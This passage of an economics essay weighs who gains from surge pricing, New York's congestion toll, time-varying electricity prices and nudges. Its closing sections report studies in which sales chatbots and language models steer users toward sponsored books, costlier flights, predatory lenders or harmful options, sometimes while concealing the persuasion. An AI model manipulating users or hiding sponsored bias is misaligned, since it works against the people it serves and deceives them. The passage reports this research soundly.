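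Binns and colleagues also calculated that Uber's revenue after driver pay rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver was on a trip. The new system probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber was still charging its old 20% commission for part of that time.

Uber told the BBC (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*) that it did not recognize the study's figures and that some of the study's claims were "totally false". It said its average weekly share had been stable for several years, although it varied between weeks and drivers, and that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. A stable average is compatible with the study's mean of 25%. Uber also calculates its share differently, by subtracting riders' discounts and third-party fees such as London's congestion charge.

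American estimates of Uber's share are higher. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), a brief from the workers' advocacy group NELP, cites a Columbia Business School study that estimated the share at about 32% when Uber began quoting fares upfront and 42% by the end of 2024. Uber itself reports a share of about 20%.

### When fares and pay come apart

The British and Houston studies make different comparisons. In Houston, Castillo compared fares that surge with fares that don't, and driver pay rose and fell with the fare in both cases. After a $2.30 booking fee, Uber kept 24% to 28% of the rest. In Britain, Binns and colleagues compared a system that linked driver pay to fares with a later one that didn't. Surge pricing could therefore have helped Houston's riders at a small cost to drivers, and the later system could still have hurt drivers in Britain.

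Uber had a practical reason to loosen the link between the rider's fare and the driver's pay. If a surge doubles the driver's pay, it adds four times as much for a $40 trip as for a $10 one, so a driver may do better by turning down short trips and waiting for a long one. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, found that drivers have less reason to do this if a surge adds a bonus to their pay instead of multiplying it. Uber adopted such bonuses, so a surge no longer had to raise the fare and the driver's pay by the same proportion.

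The separation of fares and pay can explain only part of the fall in British drivers' earnings. At an unchanged fare, a driver whose share drops from 75% to 71% loses about 5%, but average hourly pay fell by 14%. Most of the fall came from an increase in waiting time. The two measures of pay imply that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. They spent about as much time each day driving to pickups and carrying passengers as before, but more time waiting. Drivers complained to the researchers that Uber had recruited more drivers than it had extra work for, which would have this effect. The pricing change could have made the waiting worse, since Uber could now discourage riders with higher fares without paying drivers more, but the study can't show how much of the increase it caused.

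The before-and-after differences could also reflect other changes during those two years. For example, a shortage of drivers after the pandemic might have raised pay in 2022, and pay would then have fallen even without the new system. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the system's effect on pay or waiting. The drivers were volunteers recruited through Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The records also lack usable fares for the year before the change, so the 25% starting point comes from earlier trips and Uber's advertised commission.

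The system reached London months before it reached some other parts of Britain, so researchers could in principle have compared cities, as the Guangzhou study did. But Uber hasn't said exactly when it introduced the system in each region.

### Why people resent surges

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, a 1986 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, reported telephone surveys of people in Canada. In one question, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called this unfair. But 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to raise the price of lettuce by 30 cents a head when his wholesale cost rose by the same amount. The researchers concluded that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and sellers to their usual profit, so they accept a price increase that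 protects that profit but not one that takes advantage of a shortage.

To riders, a surge can look like a store raising the price of snow shovels after a storm. They see that the fare has doubled, but not the long wait it may have prevented or the higher fare Uber might otherwise charge at quiet times. If the surge brings out more cars, the comparison is unfair to Uber, because a higher price doesn't bring more shovels to the store that morning. Riders might accept a surge more readily if they knew the extra money went to drivers, but Uber's current system doesn't guarantee that it does.

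The way a price is presented also affects whether people think it is fair. In another of the surveys, 71% thought it unfair for a car dealer to charge $200 above the list price during a shortage, but only 42% objected when a dealer withdrew a $200 discount. If Uber called its peak fare the standard fare and advertised a discount at all other times, riders would pay the same amounts but would probably complain less.

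### Emergencies and caps

Riders have a better case against surges in an emergency. Castillo's estimates average over many ordinary trips, on which a rider may pay more on Friday but less on Tuesday. The data end more than four months before Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, and the model assumes unexpected surges don't prompt drivers to start work. In a flood or an attack, few extra drivers may come however high the fare, leaving riders like Ana, Ben and Chloe with one car between them. Willingness to pay is also an especially poor guide to need when some riders are trying to escape danger.

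In 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit fares in emergencies to the normal range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest. That December, fares in central Sydney surged to about four times the usual rate while a gunman held hostages in a café. After an outcry, Uber made rides out of the area free, refunded people who had already paid, and kept paying drivers the higher rate. Separating drivers' pay from fares let Uber attract drivers without charging people who were trying to get away. But Uber had to cover the cost, and free rides do nothing to reduce demand. An app that caps fares therefore still needs a queue or a limit on pickup distance to keep drivers from spending their time on long drives to distant riders.

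Permanent limits are harder to defend on the Houston evidence. Castillo lists Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore among the cities that have banned or capped surges, and notes that the Chinese company DiDi replaced surges with queues. A cap at three times the base fare would have affected very few rides in Houston, but most of those took place when free cars were scarcest. A much lower cap would come closer to the uniform fare in Castillo's simulation, and Uber could respond by raising its prices at quiet times.

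A cap on the platform's commission would deal more directly with what happened in Britain. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) describes proposals to limit the difference between what the rider pays and what the driver gets on each trip. With a £4 limit, a fare that surged from £12 to £20 would raise the driver's minimum pay from £8 to £16. The surge could still ration cars and attract drivers. Hall points out that the limit must be a sum of money, because under a percentage limit the platform could still earn more by raising fares. The limit would also have to cover every charge the platform keeps, or the company could recover the lost revenue through new fees.

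## Do people fare better when prices steer them for a public purpose?

A ride-hailing company sets fares to serve its own goals. A city that charges drivers to enter its center usually aims to make them take account of the burden they place on others. Power companies can do the same by charging more when electricity is scarce. Such prices can make the public better off as a whole, but the people who pay them may still end up worse off.

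### What one more car costs

Suppose 1,000 people drive down the same road every morning. The trip would take 10 minutes on an empty road, but each car adds 0.6 seconds to everyone's trip, so it takes 20. Each driver notices her own 20 minutes but not the 0.6 seconds she adds to every other driver's trip. Those delays add up to about 10 minutes. If everyone values a minute at 30 cents, her trip costs the other drivers about $3.

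Now suppose that 200 of the drivers could take a train instead, and driving is worth only 50 cents more to them than the train. The city introduces a toll of $2.40, which is what each car costs the others once 800 are left on the road. The 200 switch to the train, and the drive falls to 18 minutes.

| | Gain or loss per morning |
|---|---|
| Time saved by the 800 who still drive | +$480 |
| Tolls they pay | −$1,920 |
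| Loss to the 200 who take the train | −$100 |
| City's revenue | +$1,920 |
| Total | +$380 |

Total welfare rises, but the 1,000 original drivers are together $1,540 worse off until the city uses the revenue. If it gives each of them $1.92, those who still drive end up 12 cents better off and those who switched end up $1.42 better off.

Without a refund, the people who pay the toll in this example must lose, because if the faster trip were worth more than $2.40 to everyone, the 200 who left would come back. But a toll payer can gain without a refund if her time is worth much more than other people's. An electrician who values a minute at $1.50 pays $2.40 to save two minutes, which are worth $3 to her. People on other roads can also gain if those roads get faster and have no toll.

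### New York's toll

On January 5, 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, excluding two highways along the rivers. Drivers without an E-ZPass, the electronic toll tag, get a bill by mail and pay up to 50% more. The full charge applies from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends, and falls by 75% overnight. The case for a toll is strong in Manhattan. Vital City, a New York policy journal, cites an estimate that each minute of driving in the zone delays other vehicles by two minutes in total, and argues that the charge covers only a small fraction of the cost of that delay.

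The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, collects the toll. The MTA calculates in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that 11% fewer vehicles entered the area between January and October 2025 than would have without the toll. It estimated traffic without the toll from counts on October days in 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the season.

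Traffic has not rebounded under the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds from the MTA's camera counts that weekday entries were 3.4% lower from March to mid-September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%.

The size of the gain in street speeds is less certain. The MTA found that average speeds at peak toll hours rose by 4.6% between 2024 and 2025, and morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by 23%. At the Holland Tunnel, they rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles an hour. But SparkyData also reports that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has since dropped to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest on record.

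The best estimate of the toll's effect in its first months is that it made the zone's roads 11% faster, from Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues' *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025). They used Google Maps data on traffic in other American cities to estimate what speeds would have been without the toll, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the toll's effect from other causes of slow traffic, such as roadworks and double-parked trucks. In their first version, which covered only January and February 2025, they estimated 15%.

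Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone, because many of the cars that stopped entering Manhattan had been driving through Brooklyn, Queens or New Jersey to get there. When a road is close to jamming, removing a few cars can raise speeds a lot. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) found signs that some drivers had moved to crossings without a toll, but its estimates are imprecise. Both findings could be right, since a few bridges can get busier while traffic eases on most roads.

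### Who gains in New York

In a set of draft slides from 2025, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues give daily figures for each kind of trip. They value everyone's time at $40 an hour and leave out whatever the toll revenue buys.

| Type of trip | Trips per day | Average time saved | Average charge | Total gain or loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
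| Private car, toll | 274,000 | 2.8 minutes | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
| Private car, no toll | 27.3 million | 12 seconds | None | +$3.6 million |
| Taxi or ride-hailing, charge | 319,000 | 1.9 minutes | $1 | +$0.1 million |
| Taxi or ride-hailing, no charge | 381,000 | 14 seconds | None | +$0.06 million |

Private drivers gain $1.9 million a day as a group, but those who pay the toll lose about $6 a trip. The gain comes from 27 million trips that each got about 12 seconds faster. Few of those drivers would notice, and one could reasonably doubt that 12 seconds is worth anything to a person who can't use it. If such small savings are worth nothing, private drivers as a group are worse off.

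A later revision, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimates that drivers overall gain at least $14.3 million a week. According to a summary of the January 2026 revision, people driving into the zone gain only if their time is worth more than $153 an hour, while drivers as a group gain if an hour is worth at least $21. The taxi riders in Prague valued their time at about $14 an hour, and at that value New York's drivers as a group would be worse off before counting the toll revenue. At the $158 an hour that Castillo estimated for Uber riders in Houston, even the average toll payer would gain slightly.

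The daily figures count only trips that people still made in 2025, so they leave out anyone who gave up driving into Manhattan. None of those people can have lost more than the toll, because they could have paid it and had the faster trip. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* reports the governor's count of 73,000 fewer vehicles entering each day. Even at $13.50 per vehicle, the most a car pays without an E-ZPass, the loss would be less than $1 million a day, well below the $1.9 million gain.

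Some of the people who benefited weren't driving. Buses in the zone sped up by 2.3%, according to the MTA. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* estimates that ambulance crews' travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, based on 1.6 million emergencies on either side of 60th Street.

Air quality, however, has barely changed. *ICYMI* (2026), the MTA's press release for the toll's first anniversary, said pollution in the zone was down 22%, but the MTA's evaluation found no significant change in fine particles around the region. *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the city's health department also concluded the toll had made no real difference to air quality.

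### Who pays, and where the money goes

Ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50 a trip and taxi passengers 75 cents, instead of the $9 daily toll. Taxis and ride-hailing vehicles make up more than a third of weekday entries. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this arrangement is unfair to private drivers and that it makes the toll less effective because private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. The daily figures support the claim of unfairness. Taxi and ride-hailing passengers save 1.9 minutes for $1, while private drivers save 2.8 minutes for $7.90. A taxi that makes 15 trips in the zone generates more revenue than a private car, but it also spends far longer on the streets.

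Low-income drivers who enroll in a discount plan pay half price after their first ten peak trips each month. Someone who drives in on 20 weekdays in a month pays $135 instead of $180. In the first version of their study, Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone got 8 to 9% faster whether they began in rich or poor neighborhoods. Poorer drivers therefore save as much time, but the $9 toll is a larger share of their income.

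Drivers with flexible hours can avoid most of the charge. The MTA found that private cars now bunch up just before 5 a.m. and just after 9 p.m., when the toll is $2.25. It found no such pattern for trucks and taxis. A hospital cleaner whose shift starts at seven can't move her trip, so whether the toll hurts her depends mainly on whether she can take a train.

The toll raised $468 million after expenses by the end of October 2025, or nearly $1.6 million a day. Private toll payers were losing about $1.7 million a day, so refunding all the revenue to them would almost have compensated them, though some of it came from trucks and taxis. The revenue instead supports $15 billion of transit projects, including new trains, elevators and an extension of the Second Avenue Subway. Drivers who switch to the subway may eventually benefit from these projects, but those who keep driving get only a faster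 trip. The toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

The Trump administration tried to revoke the toll's approval, but a federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful. In November 2026, the administration offered $100 million to help other large cities manage congestion, including with similar tolls, as Nessen (2026) reports in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*.

### Lanes with a price that changes by the minute

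Many American highways have express lanes, whose toll rises as traffic builds up, next to free lanes. Cook and colleagues cite research showing that express lanes may slow down the free ones, so drivers could still lose even though nobody has to pay the toll.

Whether an express-lane toll helps drivers depends on how many cars the lane carries. Suppose a lane can carry 2,000 cars an hour when traffic flows but only 1,600 when it jams. A toll just high enough to prevent jams lets 400 more cars through each hour, which relieves the free lanes. If the toll is so high that only 1,200 cars an hour use the lane, 400 more have to use the free lanes. The economist Jonathan D. Hall showed in *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes* (2018) that pricing some of a highway's lanes can leave every driver better off, even before anyone spends the revenue. An operator seeking the most revenue may prefer the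 higher toll, since slow free lanes make the express lane more attractive.

Express toll lanes can benefit drivers who aren't rich, despite the nickname "Lexus lanes." Bento, Roth and Waxman found in *Avoiding Traffic Congestion Externalities?* (2020) that drivers using express lanes in Los Angeles were paying largely to avoid being late, rather than for each minute saved. A parent about to miss a daycare pickup may pay the toll once a month and be glad of the option, even if she would never pay it every day.

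### Electricity by the hour

When demand for power peaks, utilities have to run their most expensive plants and eventually build more of them. Most households pay the same rate at all hours, so someone who runs a dryer at six in the evening may pay 25 cents for a unit of power that costs a dollar to supply. Other customers cover the difference through their rates.

In Ito and colleagues' Kyoto experiment, households used less power when the price rose, but the researchers chose who got which price. When households can choose for themselves, those who join may be the ones who would save without changing when they use power. Suppose a utility replaces a flat rate of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour with 45 cents at peak hours and 20 cents otherwise. A household that uses a fifth of its power at peak hours pays the same as before. One that uses a tenth pays 10% less without changing its habits, and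 one that uses three-tenths pays 10% more. If the only households that join are those that already use little power at peak hours, the utility loses revenue and demand doesn't change.

Ito and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in Yokohama, which they describe in *Selection on Welfare Gains* (2023). They offered households a tariff that rose when power was scarce, and randomly varied how much they paid households to sign up. The households that responded most to prices were more likely to join. This favors voluntary tariffs, because the people who volunteer are the ones whose switch produces the largest gain in total welfare. Forcing everyone else onto the tariff would achieve less per household, and some of them would just pay more. The researchers used their estimates to work out how large the sign-up payment should be for different households.

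Software can respond to prices on people's behalf. An electric car parked at home from six in the evening until seven the next morning may need only three hours of charging. If it needs 21 kilowatt-hours, and power costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour in the evening and 10 cents after midnight, waiting saves $4.20, and the owner loses nothing unless she needs the car at night. Changes to heating and cooling are different because people feel them. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2025), by Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Ontario in which people used less air conditioning during the expensive hours when their thermostats adjusted automatically to the price.

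Automation is less welcome when people have forgotten agreeing to it. During a hot spell in June 2021, some Houston households found that their thermostats had been turned up remotely. They had joined a program called Smart Savers Texas in return for a sweepstakes entry, and several told the local television station KHOU that they hadn't realized that the program allowed this.

### Texas in February 2021

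Four months earlier, a price that followed the market had gone badly wrong in Texas. Griddy, an electricity retailer with about 29,000 customers, charged $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price of power. In normal weeks this was often cheaper than a fixed rate. Then a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment across the state, and more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power. The state's regulator ordered the wholesale price up to its legal maximum of $9 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a typical fixed rate of around 12 cents, and it stayed there for most of four days.

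A household with electric heating that used 50 kilowatt-hours a day would have paid $6 a day at the fixed rate and $450 at Griddy's rate. The New York Times reported that Scott Willoughby, a 63-year-old Army veteran living on Social Security near Dallas, owed $16,752.

High prices are supposed to increase supply and get people to use less. But frozen power plants couldn't start at any price, and while customers could turn off some lights, people in freezing houses couldn't safely go without heat. Griddy had urged its customers to switch to another company before the worst of the storm, but many couldn't find one that would take them in time.

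At first, the price reflected a real shortage. While the grid operator was cutting off neighborhoods, every unit of power that one house saved could have kept another warm. The blackouts it had ordered ended late on February 17, but the price stayed at $9 for about another 32 hours, so customers were still paying for a shortage that had passed. The state's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, concluded that keeping the price that high was a mistake.

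Texas's attorney general sued Griddy, alleging that it had misled customers about the risk. The company went bankrupt in March, and a settlement released about 24,000 customers from some $29 million in unpaid bills. Later that year, the state banned retailers from selling wholesale-linked plans to households.

Griddy's customers had all chosen their tariff, but that choice protected them less than it seemed to. A customer comparing plans in a mild autumn sees months of low bills and has little sense of what a rare week at $9 per kilowatt-hour would cost. New York's drivers never chose the toll, but they know the price before they set out, pay it at most once a day, and can often take a train. Their tolls also pay for transit that they can use, while Griddy's customers paid whoever still had power to sell.

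A tariff can give people a reason to use less electricity without exposing them to unlimited bills. Suppose a family buys 50 kilowatt-hours a day in advance at 12 cents each, and pays or receives the market price for any difference between that amount and what it uses. When the market price is $9 per kilowatt-hour, using 10 fewer would earn the family $90, the same reward Griddy's customers had for cutting back. If the family couldn't cut back and used all 50, it would pay $6 for the day.

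## Do nudges that shift demand help the people nudged?

A nudge can't leave anyone with a $16,752 power bill, and it usually costs little to send. Public agencies tend to judge nudges by how much they change behavior, such as how much less power households use after a text message. But people can change their behavior and end up worse off, because electricity meters don't measure all the costs of the change.

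Suppose a letter about saving gas leads two households to cut their winter bills by $10 each, and the gas company records the same saving for both. The first household had been heating an empty room without realizing it. It closes the vent, gives up nothing and is $10 better off. The second turns down the thermostat out of embarrassment. It would have paid $9 to stay warm and another $3 to be rid of its guilt about the gas it still burns, so even after saving $10 it is $2 worse off.

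The economist Edward Glaeser has argued that many nudges are in effect emotional taxes. Guilt discourages a behavior, as a toll does, but it raises no revenue, whereas tolls on New York's drivers paid for new trains.

### What households would pay for a letter

Home energy reports are one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save. By 2015, the software company Opower was regularly sending them to about 15 million households on behalf of utilities. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) tested whether the letters made recipients better off.

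Their experiment covered 19,929 gas customers of Central Hudson, a utility in upstate New York. A randomly chosen half got up to four reports during the winter of 2014–15. At the end of the winter, a survey asked these customers to choose between another year of reports and checks of various sizes. Someone who preferred four more reports and a $9 check to a $10 check alone valued the reports at $1 or more. People could also choose to give up money to avoid the reports. The utility then sent checks and reports according to the answers, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

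On average, households would pay $2.80 for a second year of reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors', according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five would pay at least $9. But 34% preferred not to get the reports even for free, and some of those households would have paid to avoid them. When the survey reminded people of the comparison with neighbors, the average amount households would pay fell by 69 cents. Households that used a lot of energy were more likely to say the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

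Evaluators usually compare the value of the energy saved with the cost of running the program. That leaves out what households spend on insulation, the time they spend adjusting thermostats, and any discomfort or guilt.

| Second year of reports | Per household |
|---|---|
| Apparent gain, ignoring those costs | $2.87 |
| Households' expense, effort, discomfort and guilt | −$2.10 |
| Gain in total welfare | $0.77 |

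The usual method therefore overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7. Allcott and Kessler calculate that if the same held for every home energy report program up to January 2017, the total overstatement would be $620 million.

The reports still passed the test, and the average recipient gained. Households answered after a year of receiving the reports, so they knew what they were choosing, but they could have misjudged how much money the reports saved them. Their willingness to pay would then be a poor guide to the benefit. These households also earned about $94,400 a year on average, and a colder living room could harm a poor or elderly household much more.

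### A label that moves the wrong people

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* how a nudge can move the average person in the right direction and still do harm. In their example, people who ignore their health may also ignore a health warning on sugary drinks, while people who already drink sensibly may take it too seriously.

Suppose a soda costs $2. A careless shopper values it at $2.50, but it is worth only $1.50 to him once the harm to his health is counted. A careful shopper has already allowed for her health and correctly values it at $2.30. Without a label both buy, so he loses 50 cents and she gains 30. Now suppose a warning label lowers one shopper's valuation by 60 cents and the other's by 10.

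| Label | Who buys | Sodas sold | Shoppers' combined surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 2 | −$0.20 |
| Mostly affects the careful shopper | The careless shopper | 1 | −$0.50 |
| Mostly affects the careless shopper | The careful shopper | 1 | +$0.30 |

Both labels halve sales, so a study that only counted sodas would rate them equally successful.

The case for a label is weaker if the government already taxes the drink at the right level. The tax corrects for the average person's overconsumption, so reducing sales further has no benefit in itself. The label can then help only by shifting purchases away from those who misjudge the drink most.

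Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to see whom real labels affect. In one, participants chose between hypothetical leases on a 23-mpg car and a 30-mpg car. The researchers used how far each person drove to calculate what the more efficient car was worth to them. In the other, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen. The researchers used questions about nutrition and self-control to estimate how far each person misjudged the drinks.

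Every label reduced demand for the less fuel-efficient car or the sugary drink, but the effects varied widely between people. People who misjudged the cars were no more likely than others to respond to the fuel labels, and the drink labels had the most effect on people who already judged well. With no tax, the drink labels slightly raised total welfare and the fuel labels slightly lowered it. With the best possible tax, both lowered it. Graphic health warnings cut demand for sugary drinks more than enlarged nutrition facts did, but produced less total welfare.

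The exact figures probably don't apply outside these experiments, as the researchers acknowledge. But the problem they identify could affect any message sent to everyone, including a request to use less power. The families who respond by turning down the heating may be the ones who already keep it low.

### How much nudges change behavior

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If households' daily power use had a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours, that would be a change of 4.3 kilowatt-hours a day.

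Published results tend to overstate effects because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. If 40 teams each test a useless nudge, about one will find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If a journal publishes only that result, the nudge looks effective. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data with statistical models that try to correct for the missing studies.

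| Type of nudge | Uncorrected average | Corrected | Corrected, using each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rearranging the choice, such as changing the default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the correction because its models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost half of nudges backfire and that researchers rarely publish those failures. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Using only the positive results, the blog estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60).

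Both analyses find that effects vary from one nudge to another, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges might work even where the average effect is zero. This makes any average hard to use, and another blog, Data Colada, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless. The largest effect in the collection came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they were served bigger portions. Replication Index found that an unusual way of measuring consumption had inflated this effect from about 0.8 standard deviations to 3.08. The study counts as a success for nudging, although it is far from obvious that eating more made the diners better off.

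An agency planning a nudge can learn more from government trials than from those in academic journals. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which test nudges for public agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and included those that failed, so publication bias could not affect the average. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8%, compared with 8.7 points, or 33%, in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

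An increase of 1.4 percentage points means 14 more people in every thousand. A letter that costs almost nothing can be well worth sending for that increase, provided those 14 benefit and the other 986 don't mind getting it.

### Choosing whom to nudge

A third of Central Hudson's customers didn't want the reports, so an obvious improvement is to stop sending reports to those customers. Allcott and Kessler used the survey answers to build an algorithm that predicts which households would produce the largest gains in total welfare. Sending reports only to those households would double the gains.

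Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft concludes that selling the reports to whoever wants them would attract too few people, because most households do nothing when a letter asks them to choose. The algorithm predicts what households would want more accurately than sign-ups would, and anyone can still opt out.

A sender with a different goal would pick different households. New York required utilities to cut energy use by a set amount each year, which gave them a reason to look for the households that would save the most gas. Suppose a utility can send reports to only two of these four households.

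| Household | Gas saved | Effort, discomfort and guilt | Gain to the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | $15 | −$3 |
| B | $10 | $11 | −$1 |
| C | $6 | $1 | +$5 |
| D | $4 | $1 | +$3 |

A utility that wants the largest energy savings picks A and B, who save $22 of gas but end up $4 worse off. If it wants to help its customers, it picks C and D, who save $10 of gas and end up $8 better off. Choosing A and B could still be right if the extra $12 of gas they save prevents more than $12 of pollution damage to others.

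The uplift models that companies use for coupons would also pick A and B, because they predict only how much a message changes what people do. To find C and D, the utility needs to know how people feel about the message. Meter readings don't show that, so Central Hudson's customers had to be asked.

### Keeping drivers on the road

Uber's nudges served a goal further from the interests of the drivers who received them. *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017) summarizes a New York Times investigation which reported that Uber had hundreds of social and data scientists experimenting with techniques from video games and elsewhere. A driver who tried to log off might see a message that she was only $10 short of earning $330. The app also offered drivers their next trip before the current one had ended, much as Netflix starts the next episode. Uber told the newspaper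 that drivers could stop whenever they liked.

Suppose a driver stays out for another half hour because of the message. Her passengers pay $16, Uber keeps $4, and she clears $9 after fuel. If she would normally want at least $12 to give up that half hour, she is $3 worse off. Uber gains $4, and riders wait less because there is another car nearby, so total welfare may well have risen. Other drivers lose a little because they share the available trips with her.

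A message at the end of a shift could also help a driver. If she is about to stop work, she might be glad to know that a concert is about to end. But an arbitrary target of $330 gives her no new information about the next half hour. The extra hours drivers work don't show whether they value such messages, but Uber could find out by offering them a choice between the messages and a few dollars, as Central Hudson did with its reports.

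### Chatbots that sell

A letter or an app notification gives everyone in a group the same message, but a chatbot can ask a shopper what she wants, answer her doubts and adjust its pitch as she replies. This makes the chatbot more useful than a fixed message and potentially much better at steering her.

The best evidence that shoppers can benefit comes from experiments at a large cross-border online retailer in 2023 and 2024, which Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help. More people bought something, while the average basket stayed about the same size. Returns didn't rise and ratings didn't fall, so there was no sign that customers regretted their purchases. Across the retailer's AI tools, less experienced customers responded most.

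That last result could mean that the tools helped people who needed information, or that they worked best on people who were easy to persuade. Fang and colleagues say their data can't separate the two. Returns are also a weak test, since a shopper may keep a mediocre purchase that is a nuisance to send back. (Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer, and a third worked there.)

In *Selling in the Wild*, a more recent trial, Tannenbaum (2026) reports that Javo, a chatbot his own company built specifically to sell, raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% on participating websites between May and September 2026. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% bought something or became a sales lead, about the same as the 11.20% who did so with human staff. Return and complaint rates stayed within limits set in advance.

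Javo learned from pairs of replies in real sales conversations to favor the reply followed by progress toward a sale over the one after which the customer stalled or left. Its objective was therefore close to Uber's, because a customer who sensibly decides not to buy counts as a failure. Separate training taught it not to invent discounts or make claims that weren't in the shop's catalog.

### Sponsored recommendations

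A company that earns money from particular products has a stronger reason to let its assistant mislead shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

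| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

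Moving from a search page to a chatbot alone made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share, yet only 22.3% of all participants in the persuasion group said they had noticed any bias. All five models had similar effects.

The chatbots rarely lied. They praised sponsored books so often that praise couldn't explain why some conversations led readers to choose one and others didn't. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. A reader might never suspect that a dull description of one book was part of a sales pitch for another.

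Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their chosen book by offering them $1 in place of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored and why, most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, though about 5 percentage points fewer kept it in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

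This suggests that the steering did little harm, as one would expect, since the sponsored books were chosen at random from a list of popular titles. But the test is crude. Someone steered from a book worth $6 to her toward one worth $3 would keep either book, so the test would miss her $3 loss. Participants also hadn't read the books yet, whereas Central Hudson's customers had a year's experience of the reports.

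Steering does more damage when the sponsored option is bad. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which 233 people discussed decisions with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three that would harm the participant in different ways. A hidden incentive was enough for agents to move people toward the harmful options. Also giving the agents a set of established manipulation techniques made them no more effective.

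Language models will also recommend a bad deal with fairly little encouragement. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models recommend flights, with instructions that suggested, but didn't require, favoring certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, GPT-5.1 suggested a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, in 71% of cases.

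On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of travelers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Every traveler faced the same fares, but richer travelers would have paid more on average if they had all followed the advice, as they might under personalized pricing. But no real travelers took part, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Does telling people help?

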